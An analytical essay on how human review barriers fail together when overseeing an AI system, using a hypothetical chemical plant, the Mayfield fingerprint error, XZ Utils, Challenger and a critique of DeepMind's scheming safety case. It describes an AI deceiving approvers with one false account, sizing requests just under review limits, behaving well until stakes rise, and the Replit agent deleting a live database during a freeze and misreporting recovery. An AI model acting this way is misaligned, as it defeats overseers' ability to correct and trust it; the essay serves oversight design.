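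Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's hypotheses into a computer simulation. Common-mode error could make the system less secure as guards were added. Shirking wasted resources and made the common-mode problem worse, while overcompensation did not cause backfiring. These results follow from Sagan's assumptions and don't measure how much real guards shirk.

In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn accepts that guards affect one another's performance and adds that a larger force may weaken their sense of being valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards as some evidence of such effects at American nuclear plants. But he points out that Sagan's arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. As Sagan himself acknowledges, they don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding guards.

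The arithmetic supports Bunn if the reviewers' errors are independent. If the plant's three approvers all became careless enough to double their miss rates to 20%, they would jointly miss 0.8% of harmful changes. This is eight times the claimed rate but still well below the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss. The three would do worse than that reviewer only if each missed more than 46%.

Trust transfer removes most of this margin. If everyone follows the operator's signature, the joint miss rate equals the operator's miss rate. An operator who expects two more checks may relax and miss 15%, which leaves the plant worse off with three approvers than with one who knew nobody else would check. Hiding earlier verdicts from later reviewers wouldn't prevent this, because the operator relaxes before anyone has signed.

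The Process Improvement Institute, the consultancy where Bridges and colleagues work, has a rule of thumb that analysts should count people who check each other as one person once they have worked together for more than three days. This is practitioner judgement, and the three-day threshold was not measured. It seems reasonable that people who get on well start to trust each other's work, though the speed must vary a lot with the people and the job. The operator and the engineer passed LOPA's work-group rule because they belong to different groups, but they would fail this one if they have dealt with each other for years.

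### The fingerprint on the Madrid bag

Rank, effort and inference are hard to tell apart in real cases. The FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield is a good example because investigators examined it so closely. In March 2004, bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people and injured 1,400 (Los Angeles Times, 2006). Spanish police found a bag of detonators and asked the FBI for help with a fingerprint on it. An FBI examiner named Green matched the print to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. John Massey, a retired examiner working under contract, verified the match. Their unit chief, Wieners, reviewed it and agreed, as did Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed outside expert, but all four were wrong. According to a later report by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI withdrew the match and apologised.

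A panel of seven fingerprint experts convened by the FBI concluded that knowing Green's verdict had "tainted" the examinations by Massey and Wieners. However, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* finds too little evidence that the verification procedure biased Massey. He had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of using the digital copies, he did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion, and several colleagues said another examiner's verdict would not have swayed him. But Massey declined to be interviewed and left no notes on his reasoning, so the evidence about him comes from other people.

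Wieners is a clearer case. He told the investigators that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review, and that he had looked over their results without doing a complete examination. He ran the unit, so he wasn't deferring to rank. Because no policy required him to verify the match, his agreement is weak evidence about the formal procedure, but it is good evidence that a third signature can add very little.

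The Inspector General treats Moses's agreement as a sign that the FBI's procedure may not have been to blame, since an outsider had no colleagues to offend. That is a good reason to doubt that Moses agreed out of deference, but a much weaker reason to doubt that he took the FBI's verdict as evidence. He knew what the FBI had concluded, and he later said that after he had found eight matching features, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

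Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve trust, is that the case was unusually hard. As many as ten features of the print were in similar positions on Mayfield's finger and on that of the true source, a man named Daoud. This was partly because of how the FBI found Mayfield. Its computer searched the prints of more than 47 million people for the closest resemblance, so if the right person wasn't in the database, it would return whoever was most likely to confuse an examiner. One member of the panel had come across 25 to 30 false matches in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had started with a computer search. The search selected hard cases as effectively as a manipulating source would, even though it wasn't designed to mislead anyone.

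The difficulty doesn't fully explain the error, because the prints also differed in ways that the Inspector General thought should have ruled out a match. Green charted 15 matching features, but five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger. He probably read them into the blurred print after seeing Mayfield's clear one. FBI policy required a supervisor's written approval for a match with fewer than 12 features, and without those five Green would have had only 10. His error could therefore have removed a later check, although the supervisor would probably have been Wieners, who agreed with the match anyway.

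Refusals seem to have been extremely rare in the unit. Wieners could not remember having to settle a single dispute between an examiner and a verifier since he took over in 2001, though the unit had made thousands of identifications in that time. The first examiners may have been very careful, or the verifiers may have caught almost none of their mistakes, and the number of disputes can't show which. The procedure gave verifiers reasons to keep quiet. A disagreement went to a supervisor, whose ruling could imply that a colleague had made a mistake, and one panel member worried that a junior verifier might not feel comfortable contradicting a supervisor. The panel recommended blind verification, in which the verifier doesn't know the first examiner's verdict.

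Earlier approvals also affected how the FBI responded when another agency disagreed. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" without having found out why the Spanish result differed, and Wieners travelled to Madrid mainly to explain the FBI's position. The Inspector General blames the laboratory's faith in its own examiners. If each checker had held a veto, the Spanish result would have blocked the identification, but the FBI already had several approvals that seemed to outweigh it.

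### Half a second at login

The XZ Utils attack of 2024 is an example of trust moving between organisations. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021. In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had been having mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish releases.

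Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or proved that the same people ran the complaining accounts, though many security researchers suspect they did. There is no sign that an AI system was involved, but the method resembles that of the agent in AISI's 2026 incident, which invented people to pressure a maintainer. That maintainer was asked to accept one malicious change and refused. Collin faced a longer campaign and gave up something more valuable, the ability to publish releases, which removes the need for someone else to approve each change.

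In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden back door. On certain Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote computers. Part of the code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository, so volunteers who read the repository would not have seen how the code was activated.

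The organisations that distribute Linux were the next barrier. Each could have refused the new version, at least for its own users, but a distributor handles thousands of programs and can't read every line of each release. It relies heavily on the maintainers, and Jia Tan had done more than two years of good work under that name. Test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used distributions, included the compromised release. Richard Jones, who worked on Fedora's packages, later said that Jia Tan had spent weeks pressing for the release to be included. He and his colleagues had also worked with Jia Tan to fix some error warnings, which turned out to come from the back door.

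Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the back door while running performance tests, for which he wanted as little other activity on his computer as possible. Failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time, and a login attempt that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the compromised version had reached most distributions' stable releases.

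Freund had no role in approving XZ Utils, and his evidence came from a timer that no maintainer or distributor could influence. His discovery was also very lucky. A better-written back door might have added no noticeable delay, and Freund said that finding this one had taken a lot of coincidences.

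## Gradual acceptance of departures across several layers

Distributors trusted Jia Tan's release in 2024 partly because the earlier work had been good. Over many cases, approvals can also change the standard that reviewers apply, even if the reviewers never see one another's signatures. Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. It can weaken several layers together if the reviewers at every layer judge what is normal by the same history of accepted cases.

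### How NASA got used to damaged O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints of its booster rockets against hot gas, and one joint leaked. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA had over the preceding years come to accept damage to these rings.

After some flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a ring. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they looked for the cause and tried to fix it, for instance by adding heat-resistant putty. They judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again and returned. When they next found erosion, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its requirements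 for the rings instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint.

NASA always halted flights for problems that were clearly a threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but Vaughan argues that the evidence about the O-rings was hard to read at the time. After a flight with damage, the next might have less or none, so a fix seemed to have worked. Some damage went beyond the accepted range, but in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

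Before each launch, the engineers' risk assessments went up through a four-tier Flight Readiness Review, which was formal and adversarial. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion. But the upper tiers depended on the project groups for both data and analysis, so each started from the previous tier's judgement that the rings were safe to fly. Vaughan writes that the review "ratified" the pattern instead of reversing it. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way the organisation passed information along hid how serious the erosion was, although no individual was hiding it. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests to challenge the assessments. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it inspected only occasionally.

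The same thing happened with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, which led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated that accident, so its report is not an independent test of her theory. Two accidents also can't show how often accepted anomalies end in disaster, because nobody investigates the programmes that accept them and have no accident. Still, the two cases are good evidence that several tiers of honest, well-informed reviewers can accept a growing risk together.

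### Twenty steps of 2%

Suppose the plant's operator, engineer and board each accept any increase of up to 2% over the last high-pressure alarm setting they approved. If the alarm is first set at 8 bar, n approved increases can raise it to 8 × 1.02ⁿ bar.

| Approved steps | Alarm setting | Rise since the last approval | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.16 bar | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 8.83 bar | 2% | 10% |
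| 9 | 9.56 bar | 2% | 20% |
| 20 | 11.9 bar | 2% | 49% |

The ninth step takes the alarm past 9.5 bar, where the responder has only six minutes to act. All three reviewers would have refused a single jump to that level. An auditor who checked each approval against the 2% rule would find no misses.

This can happen without the reviewers talking to each other, because they all measure from the same accepted value and each approval moves the baseline for all three. If the operator allows 2%, the engineer 3% and the board 5%, all three will approve steps of 2%. Stricter limits only slow the process down. If every reviewer allowed just 1%, the alarm setting would pass 9.5 bar after 18 steps instead of nine.

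One reviewer with a fixed reference can stop the gradual increase. If the board always compares the proposal with the original 8 bar and refuses any total rise above 10%, it refuses the fifth step. Even if it misses that step, the alarm can't pass 9.5 bar without four more approvals. If the board misses 1 case in 10 and judges each step independently, it would miss all five once in 100,000 times. But if it uses the first setting it wrongly approves as its new reference, the chance of missing all five goes back to 1 in 10.

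The reference has to be correct, and the AI system must not be able to edit it. When the plant has a good reason to change it, someone should redo the original safety analysis instead of arguing that the new value is close to the last one. After Columbia, NASA similarly set up an engineering centre to recheck anomalies that engineers had declared harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle programme.

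Other plants may not provide a fixed reference. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that industry practice becomes the baseline where there is no mature standard, and that AI development is now in that position. A board member who phones another plant to ask its alarm setting will learn little if the same AI system has been nudging that setting upwards too.

A limit on one number also fails to catch steps that are each acceptable but harmful in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine unless the user remembers what went into the report.

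Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests like this each. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the exact details of the action, the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. A version that turned the same facts into a statement of the combined effect lowered this to 24.2%, though the further drop could be chance. The original instruction is a kind of fixed reference, but it appeared together with the log, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped by itself. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the combined statement.

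### Drift with and without a plan

This can happen without the AI system planning it. The operator may be tired of false alarms, and the system may in good faith propose a slightly higher alarm threshold each time the operator complains. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* stresses that the process doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an AI system could erode a company's safeguards. A system with aims of its own could deliberately weaken them through routine work, for instance by slightly lowering the pass mark on a safety test. Or a system with no such aims could do good work for so long that people give it more freedom, check it less and lose their understanding of what it does. In the judgement of the six-person review team, the unplanned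 kind is "highly plausible" without robust oversight, while the deliberate kind has low to moderate but rising plausibility.

The alarm ends up at 9.56 bar in both cases, but the remedy differs. If nobody intended the drift, restoring the old setting and explaining the problem may be enough. But a source that chose each step so that the reviewers would accept it may start again with a different setting.

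To tell the two apart, the plant needs a log of every request, including those the reviewers refused or the system withdrew. Each entry should give the time, the reason offered, the change from both the previous and the original value, and how much other work the reviewers had that day. The AI system must not write this log. Hossain and colleagues' design uses a separate recorder that captures what the agent did without relying on the agent's own description. It also marks missing evidence as unknown rather than safe.

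Requests from an honest source should follow events at the plant, such as a run of false alarms or a new catalyst. They should vary in size, and some should lower the alarm limit. If a source is tailoring its requests to get past the reviewers, they will tend to bunch just below the 2% allowance and arrive on busy days. The plant can test this by cutting the allowance to 1%. If the requests shrink to just under 1% and arrive twice as often, the allowance was determining their size.

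That result wouldn't prove bad intent, because people also split up requests to avoid paperwork, but it would be enough reason to stop treating each request as a separate small change. Somebody also has to read the log. Someone who compared the alarm settings once a month would notice the 49% rise that none of the approvers saw.

### How approval changes with practice

Software developers who use AI agents provide some of the best data on how people's checking changes over time. An agent typically asks permission before it runs a command or edits a file, and the developer can refuse. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, found that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

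New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The Decoder notes that experienced users still don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but experienced users still let about 91% of turns pass without interrupting.

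Some of the rise in automatic approval probably comes from people changing a default setting they never liked, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Interrupting an action is also a poor substitute for approving it beforehand if the harm is quick. A developer can usually undo a bad edit, but an operator who interrupts after the alarm limit has changed may be too late.

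Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up, can set in within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

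Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with that check, so it has a commercial interest in human reviewers performing poorly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. That could explain why they caught so few dangerous commands overall, but not why they caught fewer later, unless the people who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

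In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar combination of habits when they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time and 20.6% approved by default, but 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only mean that the person is tired.

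Approval fatigue seems to matter in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval. These reports don't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, since people rarely report sessions that go well.

Fatigue makes the layers tend to fail together, much as a moving baseline does. If the plant's AI system sends all three approvers 60 requests a day, they will all become less attentive as the day goes on, and the system can put a harmful change near the end of the queue. If the approvers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers but otherwise made their mistakes independently, all three would miss a harmful change 57% of the time early in the day and 86% later. Real engineers reviewing safety settings should do much better,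 though Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

Rules written in advance may not solve this, even though fatigue doesn't affect them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that users wrote themselves with approving each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that among 113 participants, the self-written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had to decide later, and they then approved most of the overreach. A limit on changes to the plant's alarm therefore protects the alarm only if it blocks a change outright instead of asking someone to approve it.

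### When a clean record is evidence of safety

Checking less after good performance is often reasonable. Attention is limited, and a manager who checked an engineer with ten years' experience as closely as a trainee would have less time for riskier work. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of the plan rejections surely reflect taste, but people may review a few important decisions better than hundreds of trivial ones.

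A clean record supports relaxing the checks only if it is long enough. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost. If every flight carried the same risk, 24 successes would rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of an AI system's proposals are harmful, the plant would need about 3,000 consecutive proposals with no harmful ones. Someone would also have to check all 3,000 properly, because a harmful proposal that goes unnoticed looks the same in the record as a safe one. Relaxing the checks therefore makes the later part of the record less informative.

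The earlier cases must also resemble the coming ones. Before the last launch, engineers warned about the low temperatures but, Columbia Magazine reports, did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. Earlier flights in warmer weather could not settle that question. The rings had also come back damaged, so counting only safe returns left out the most useful evidence.

A source that behaves well until the stakes rise creates a different problem. A clean record is evidence that a source is safe only to the extent that an unsafe source would be less likely to produce it. Suppose the plant's staff start with three possibilities for their new AI system. A sound system never proposes a harmful change, a careless one does so 2% of the time, and a waiting one behaves perfectly until a harmful change would be worth the risk of discovery. The system then makes 200 routine proposals,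 and careful checks find nothing wrong with any of them.

| Kind of system | Probability at the start | Probability after 200 clean proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 93.8% |
| Careless | 15% | 0.3% |
| Waiting | 5% | 5.9% |

The record almost rules out carelessness, because a careless system would have less than a 2% chance of making 200 proposals with none harmful. But neither this record nor a longer one of routine proposals can distinguish a sound system from a waiting one, since both would produce it. The record even makes a waiting system slightly more likely, because the probability lost by the careless system is shared among the other possibilities.

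If the plant drops its second review after 200 clean proposals, a system waiting to misbehave only has to behave well for that long. It would be safer to relax review according to how much harm a change could do. The plant could let the system adjust the wording of a maintenance reminder without review, and keep the full review for alarm limits however good the system's record is. Anthropic similarly recommends that people using its agent review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it made automated checking the default.

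## Manipulation as a degradation factor on both sides of the bow-tie

Even a full review can end in the wrong approval, so the plant also has an alarm responder and an incident lead. They are barriers on the right-hand side of its bow-tie, which limit the harm after control is lost. When something goes wrong, they may ask the same AI system that misled the approvers to explain it, so the right-hand side can fail for the same reason as the left.

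The plant's bow-tie needs a different top event to show this. McLeod and Randle list, among the common faults of bow-ties, top events that occur too close in time to the deaths and losses. The runaway reaction used so far is a fair example, because it leaves the alarm responder little to do. A better top event is a safety setting changed to a value outside its safe limits.

The hazard and the consequences stay the same. The threat is an unsafe proposal from the AI system. The operator, the process engineer and the approval board stand between that proposal and the top event. Once the unsafe setting is in force, weeks may pass before anything happens. If the reaction then starts to overheat, the alarm responder can shut it down. If the shutdown comes too late, the incident lead can order emergency cooling and clear the site.

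### Where to put a deceived engineer

An analyst could put "manipulation by the AI system" at the far left of this diagram as a threat, or attach it to each barrier as a degradation factor. Safety engineers have had nearly the same debate about where to put human error.

Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*, use the example of a fuel tank that could overflow, as one did at Buncefield. A poor bow-tie lists "operator error" as the threat. By their definition, a threat must be able to cause the top event if nothing stops it, and a failed barrier can't do that by itself. They replace "operator error" with more gasoline flowing into the tank than it has room for. The operator's failure to respond to the high-level alarm becomes a degradation factor on the alarm barrier.

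Manipulation mostly acts as a degradation factor, which weakens a barrier but does not cause the top event by itself. If the AI system convinces the engineer that a dangerous limit is safe, but nobody proposes that limit, the plant keeps running as before. If someone does propose it, the unsafe proposal leads to the top event because the manipulation has removed the engineer's check that would have stopped it.

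The choice also affects what people do about the problem. If a company lists "manipulation" as a threat, it will probably draw barriers such as awareness training and a policy on AI use, neither of which can stop a bad setting from taking effect. Manton and colleagues similarly argue that human error is too generic a threat to have meaningful barriers. If the analyst instead attaches manipulation to the engineer's review as a degradation factor, they would ask how a misleading account could get past that check.

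Both groups let the analyst follow that question into a second, lower-level bow-tie, where the failure of the engineer's review is the top event and the misleading account is the threat. Measures against the misleading account, such as having the engineer collect test results directly from the laboratory, are still only degradation controls, because none of them can stop a bad setting on its own. The analyst could add a third level to examine why the laboratory's results might arrive late. Some critics told CIEHF that companies had no time for so many levels, and McLeod and Randle answer that each company can decide how many it needs.

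This method was new in 2017, and its developers had fatigue, alarm overload and badly designed screens in mind. Using it for manipulation seems a natural extension. Applying it this way also preserves Manton and colleagues' point that operators prevent far more harm than they cause. A diagram that shows people only as things an AI system can exploit would omit that point.

### When it is a threat as well

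Not everyone accepts that human factors belong only on the barriers. In *Human Factors in Bowtie Modeling*, Zitman compares the view that a human factor can be either a threat or an escalation factor (the older name for a degradation factor) with the view that it can only be an escalation factor. Zitman links the first view to Safety-I thinking, which focuses on how things go wrong, and the second to Safety-II, which focuses on how people usually make things go right.

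Manton and colleagues partly accept the first view, in that they allow a very specific error, such as opening a valve too soon, as a threat on the main path, although they don't think it ideal. Some manipulation is that specific. For example, the AI system might persuade a technician to type a new shutdown temperature straight into the control system without waiting for approval. That leads to the top event unless a barrier stops it, so it deserves its own line on the left of the diagram. The three approvers don't appear on that line because they never see the change. The plant needs a different barrier there, such as a lock that rejects any value without an approved change number.

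In the AISI incident of 2026, the malicious code was the threat, and the agent's pressure on the maintainer was a degradation factor. If the agent had instead talked someone with publishing rights into releasing the code unreviewed, the manipulation would have been part of the threat.

### One account, five people

Suppose the plant's AI system proposes raising the reactor's automatic shutdown temperature from 180°C to 195°C, although anything above 185°C is unsafe. The system says that a temperature probe, which is in fact accurate, has read 15 degrees too high since the last catalyst change, so the reactor keeps shutting down before it actually reaches 180°C.

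| Barrier | What the false account leads this person to believe | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The recent shutdowns were unnecessary | Scorched product from those batches |
| Process engineer | 195°C on the display means 180°C in the reactor | A reading from a second thermometer |
| Approval board | The change costs nothing in safety | The workshop's calibration certificate |
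| Alarm responder | 192°C on the display means 177°C, so there is time to wait | A separately wired pressure gauge |
| Incident lead | Gentle cooling will be enough | A procedure that says to trust the highest reading |

The system needs only one lie to get the change approved. Three weeks later, the same lie makes the responder slower to recognize that the reactor is overheating, and then causes the incident lead to choose the wrong kind of cooling.

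The lie also becomes more convincing as more people accept it. A responder who distrusts the AI system might look up the change record instead, and find that an operator, an engineer and a board have all accepted that the probe is faulty. This trust transfer across the top event would work even if the AI system had nothing more to do with the reactor after the approval.

Some changes weaken the right-hand side even when no one gives a false account. Raising the pressure alarm to 9.5 bar leaves the responder only six minutes to act, which is too little time even for a well-informed responder. An analyst should look for such changes first, because they can happen even when the source is entirely honest.

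The two sides differ in how much time people have to check. An engineer can wait a day for a second thermometer, but a responder may have 20 minutes. The two sides also tend to have different owners. According to McLeod and Randle, people often see prevention barriers as belonging to engineering and management, and mitigation barriers to operations. This split looks like independence on an organisation chart, but it may also mean that nobody is responsible for the account that both departments rely on.

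An ordinary bow-tie diagram would show the false account as five boxes, one under each barrier. A reader could easily mistake them for five separate problems and multiply their probabilities.

To handle this in a fault tree, the analyst gives an event the same name on every branch where it appears, and the calculation counts it once. The plant could do something similar in a bow-tie by giving the shared account a label, such as "AI-1", and printing it in one colour on every barrier that the account can reach. A single lower-level diagram for AI-1 would then have the failure of all the marked barriers as its top event.

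The analyst also needs a way to decide who gets the label. McLeod and Randle include a sample performance standard for a crane driver, with an entry for the information the driver needs. The plant could add the origin of each piece of information, traced back past the first document. A spreadsheet exported by the AI system would count as coming from that system, even if a colleague emailed it. Any two barriers that depend on the same origin would get the same label, and one named person should be responsible for it.

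### The rollback that worked

A real example of misdirected recovery comes from software. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SaaStr later wrote that the development and live versions had shared one database, and that the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters.

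On the left-hand side, no one approved the deletion, because the agent didn't ask. The freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin found no way to enforce it. On the right-hand side, the agent's account hindered recovery twice. PC Gamer reports that the agent first told Lemkin the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had happened since his last login. It admitted the deletion only when he asked, and then told him it was irreversible. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback restored the data.

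This doesn't establish that the agent meant to mislead him. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought it might have made up the answer or might not have known about the recovery options. A Replit spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) said the agent had "hallucinated", meaning it had produced a false statement without any basis. Replit was explaining its own product, but the explanation is plausible. The agent's claim in its apology that it had panicked is also weak evidence, because the same agent had made the false claim about the rollback. The case also involved only one person, so it can't show how often several people would fail together.

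The Replit incident does show how little a source has to do to defeat a recovery. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's claim that his data could not be recovered, it would have stayed lost even though a working copy existed. The Stack points out that Replit's public introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

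Replit responded by making the agent search the documentation before it answered. That should reduce honest mistakes, but the user still relies on the agent's account of the documentation. The plant's incident lead would do better to have the recovery procedure on paper. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that he recommends leaving critical changes to a fixed script, which can also create an "undo file" recording the original state. If the plant's script made one for every approved setting and the incident lead kept a copy, the lead could easily test a false claim that the old limit couldn't be restored. An undo file restores only the setting, so it can't cool a reactor that has already overheated.

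### From 10,000 years to 11

The plant claims one serious outcome in 10,000 years by multiplying all five miss rates as if the barriers were independent. With ten harmful proposals a year, that is 10 × 0.1⁵. If each barrier after the first instead has a 55% chance of missing what the previous one missed, which is the "high" dependence level in THERP, the result is 10 × 0.1 × 0.55⁴, or about 0.09 serious outcomes a year (one every 11 years).

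| Dependence between the barriers | Serious outcomes per year | One every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| High among the three approvers only | 0.003 | 330 years |
| High within each side, none between the sides | 0.017 | 60 years |
| High throughout | 0.092 | 11 years |
| Complete | 1 | 1 year |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has counted the plant's harmful proposals or measured its miss rates. The calculation also pessimistically assumes that every unsafe setting eventually makes the reaction overheat.

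Still, the rows are useful to compare. The 60-year and 11-year rows differ only in whether whatever misled the approvers also reaches the alarm responder. If it doesn't, the plant is safer by a factor of 5.5, even if the approvers and the incident lead do no better.

An analyst who followed THERP's usual questions about function, place and time might never consider the 11-year row. The responder works weeks after the board's decision, in another room and on a different task. These differences suggest little dependence between the two sides, even if everyone believes the same story about the temperature probe.

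The interval could be shorter than 11 years. If the shared condition from the earlier example with one bad case in twenty reaches all five barriers, one serious outcome gets through about every six years.

### What DeepMind assumed about oversight

AI companies rely on human barriers too. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that depends on them. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend). One premise is that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. If so, an AI system under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause it.

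*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, concludes that DeepMind asserted this premise without demonstrating it. DeepMind had labelled the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the review team found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. The safety case also didn't specify who would review the model's work, who could block an action or how quickly anyone could step in. Without those details, an analyst couldn't draw this oversight as a barrier on a bow-tie or quantify it.

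The review team gives two examples of ordinary oversight failing. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Both are good counterexamples to the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, but weaker evidence about manipulation, because nobody was trying to deceive a reviewer.

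The review also makes points that are closer to the plant's problem. Many copies of an AI system share the same parameters, so they can all fail in the same way. The system's output can manipulate the people who check it. And if AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logs that later oversee AI systems, the oversight depends on the systems it is supposed to control. The plant would have this problem if its AI system drafted the incident lead's emergency procedure. A false statement about the probe could then reach the right-hand side of the bow-tie even if nobody consulted the system during the emergency.

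The review also cites DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The review team says elsewhere that weak oversight or time pressure could account for results like these, so they aren't a general miss rate for reviewers. But if the plant's five barriers had miss rates in that range, a serious outcome would get through every 19 years at the low end and about every two years at the high end, even with fully independent barriers.

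DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing its argument in enough detail for outsiders to criticise, and for listing several of these doubts itself. The review team had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether the safety case had influenced a decision to use the model or was only exploratory research. The team says its objections don't show that severe harm will occur. It found that DeepMind had not shown the oversight to be good enough, not that the oversight had failed.

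To do better, a company would need to describe the people and the AI system together. The review team built its own model, partly to show where a single failure could affect several controls. Its eleven components include the person who sets the task, the human reviewer, the system's memory, its tools, the monitors and the logs. The plant could use a diagram like this to decide which of its five barriers should carry the AI-1 label.

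### How many credits should the plant take?

Once the labels are on the diagram, the plant can decide how many factors of 0.1 it may use in its calculation. A workable rule starts by supposing that the AI system's account is false:

1. For each barrier, write down the fact that would lead this person to stop a harmful change or recognise an emergency.
2. Trace the fact to its origin. If the AI system wrote it, selected it or could alter it, the barrier is linked.
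3. Give all the linked barriers one credit between them, whichever side of the top event they are on.
4. Give another credit only to a barrier whose deciding fact comes from elsewhere, if its owner can show that people really use that fact and that no other common cause connects it to a barrier with a credit.

This applies LOPA's broader test of independence to where people get their information, much as HSE does for operators who rely on the control system's own display.

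In the example of the temperature probe, all five people depend on the AI system's account, so the plant gets one credit and has to expect one serious outcome a year. If the plant gives the incident lead a separate thermometer and a procedure written without the AI system, it gets a second credit, and the estimate drops to one in ten years. If the engineer also has to test the probe before approving the change, the plant gets a third credit, and the estimate drops to one in 100 years, which is the rate the plant originally claimed for its approvers alone.

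The obvious objection is that counting all the linked reviewers as one barrier is too severe. With high dependence throughout, the calculation gives one serious outcome at the plant every 11 years, but crediting the reviewers as a single barrier gives one every year. People who read the same account still bring different memories to it, and the operator may well remember the scorched batches. The rule could even do harm, because a manager looking for savings might remove four of the five barriers if they add nothing to the calculation.

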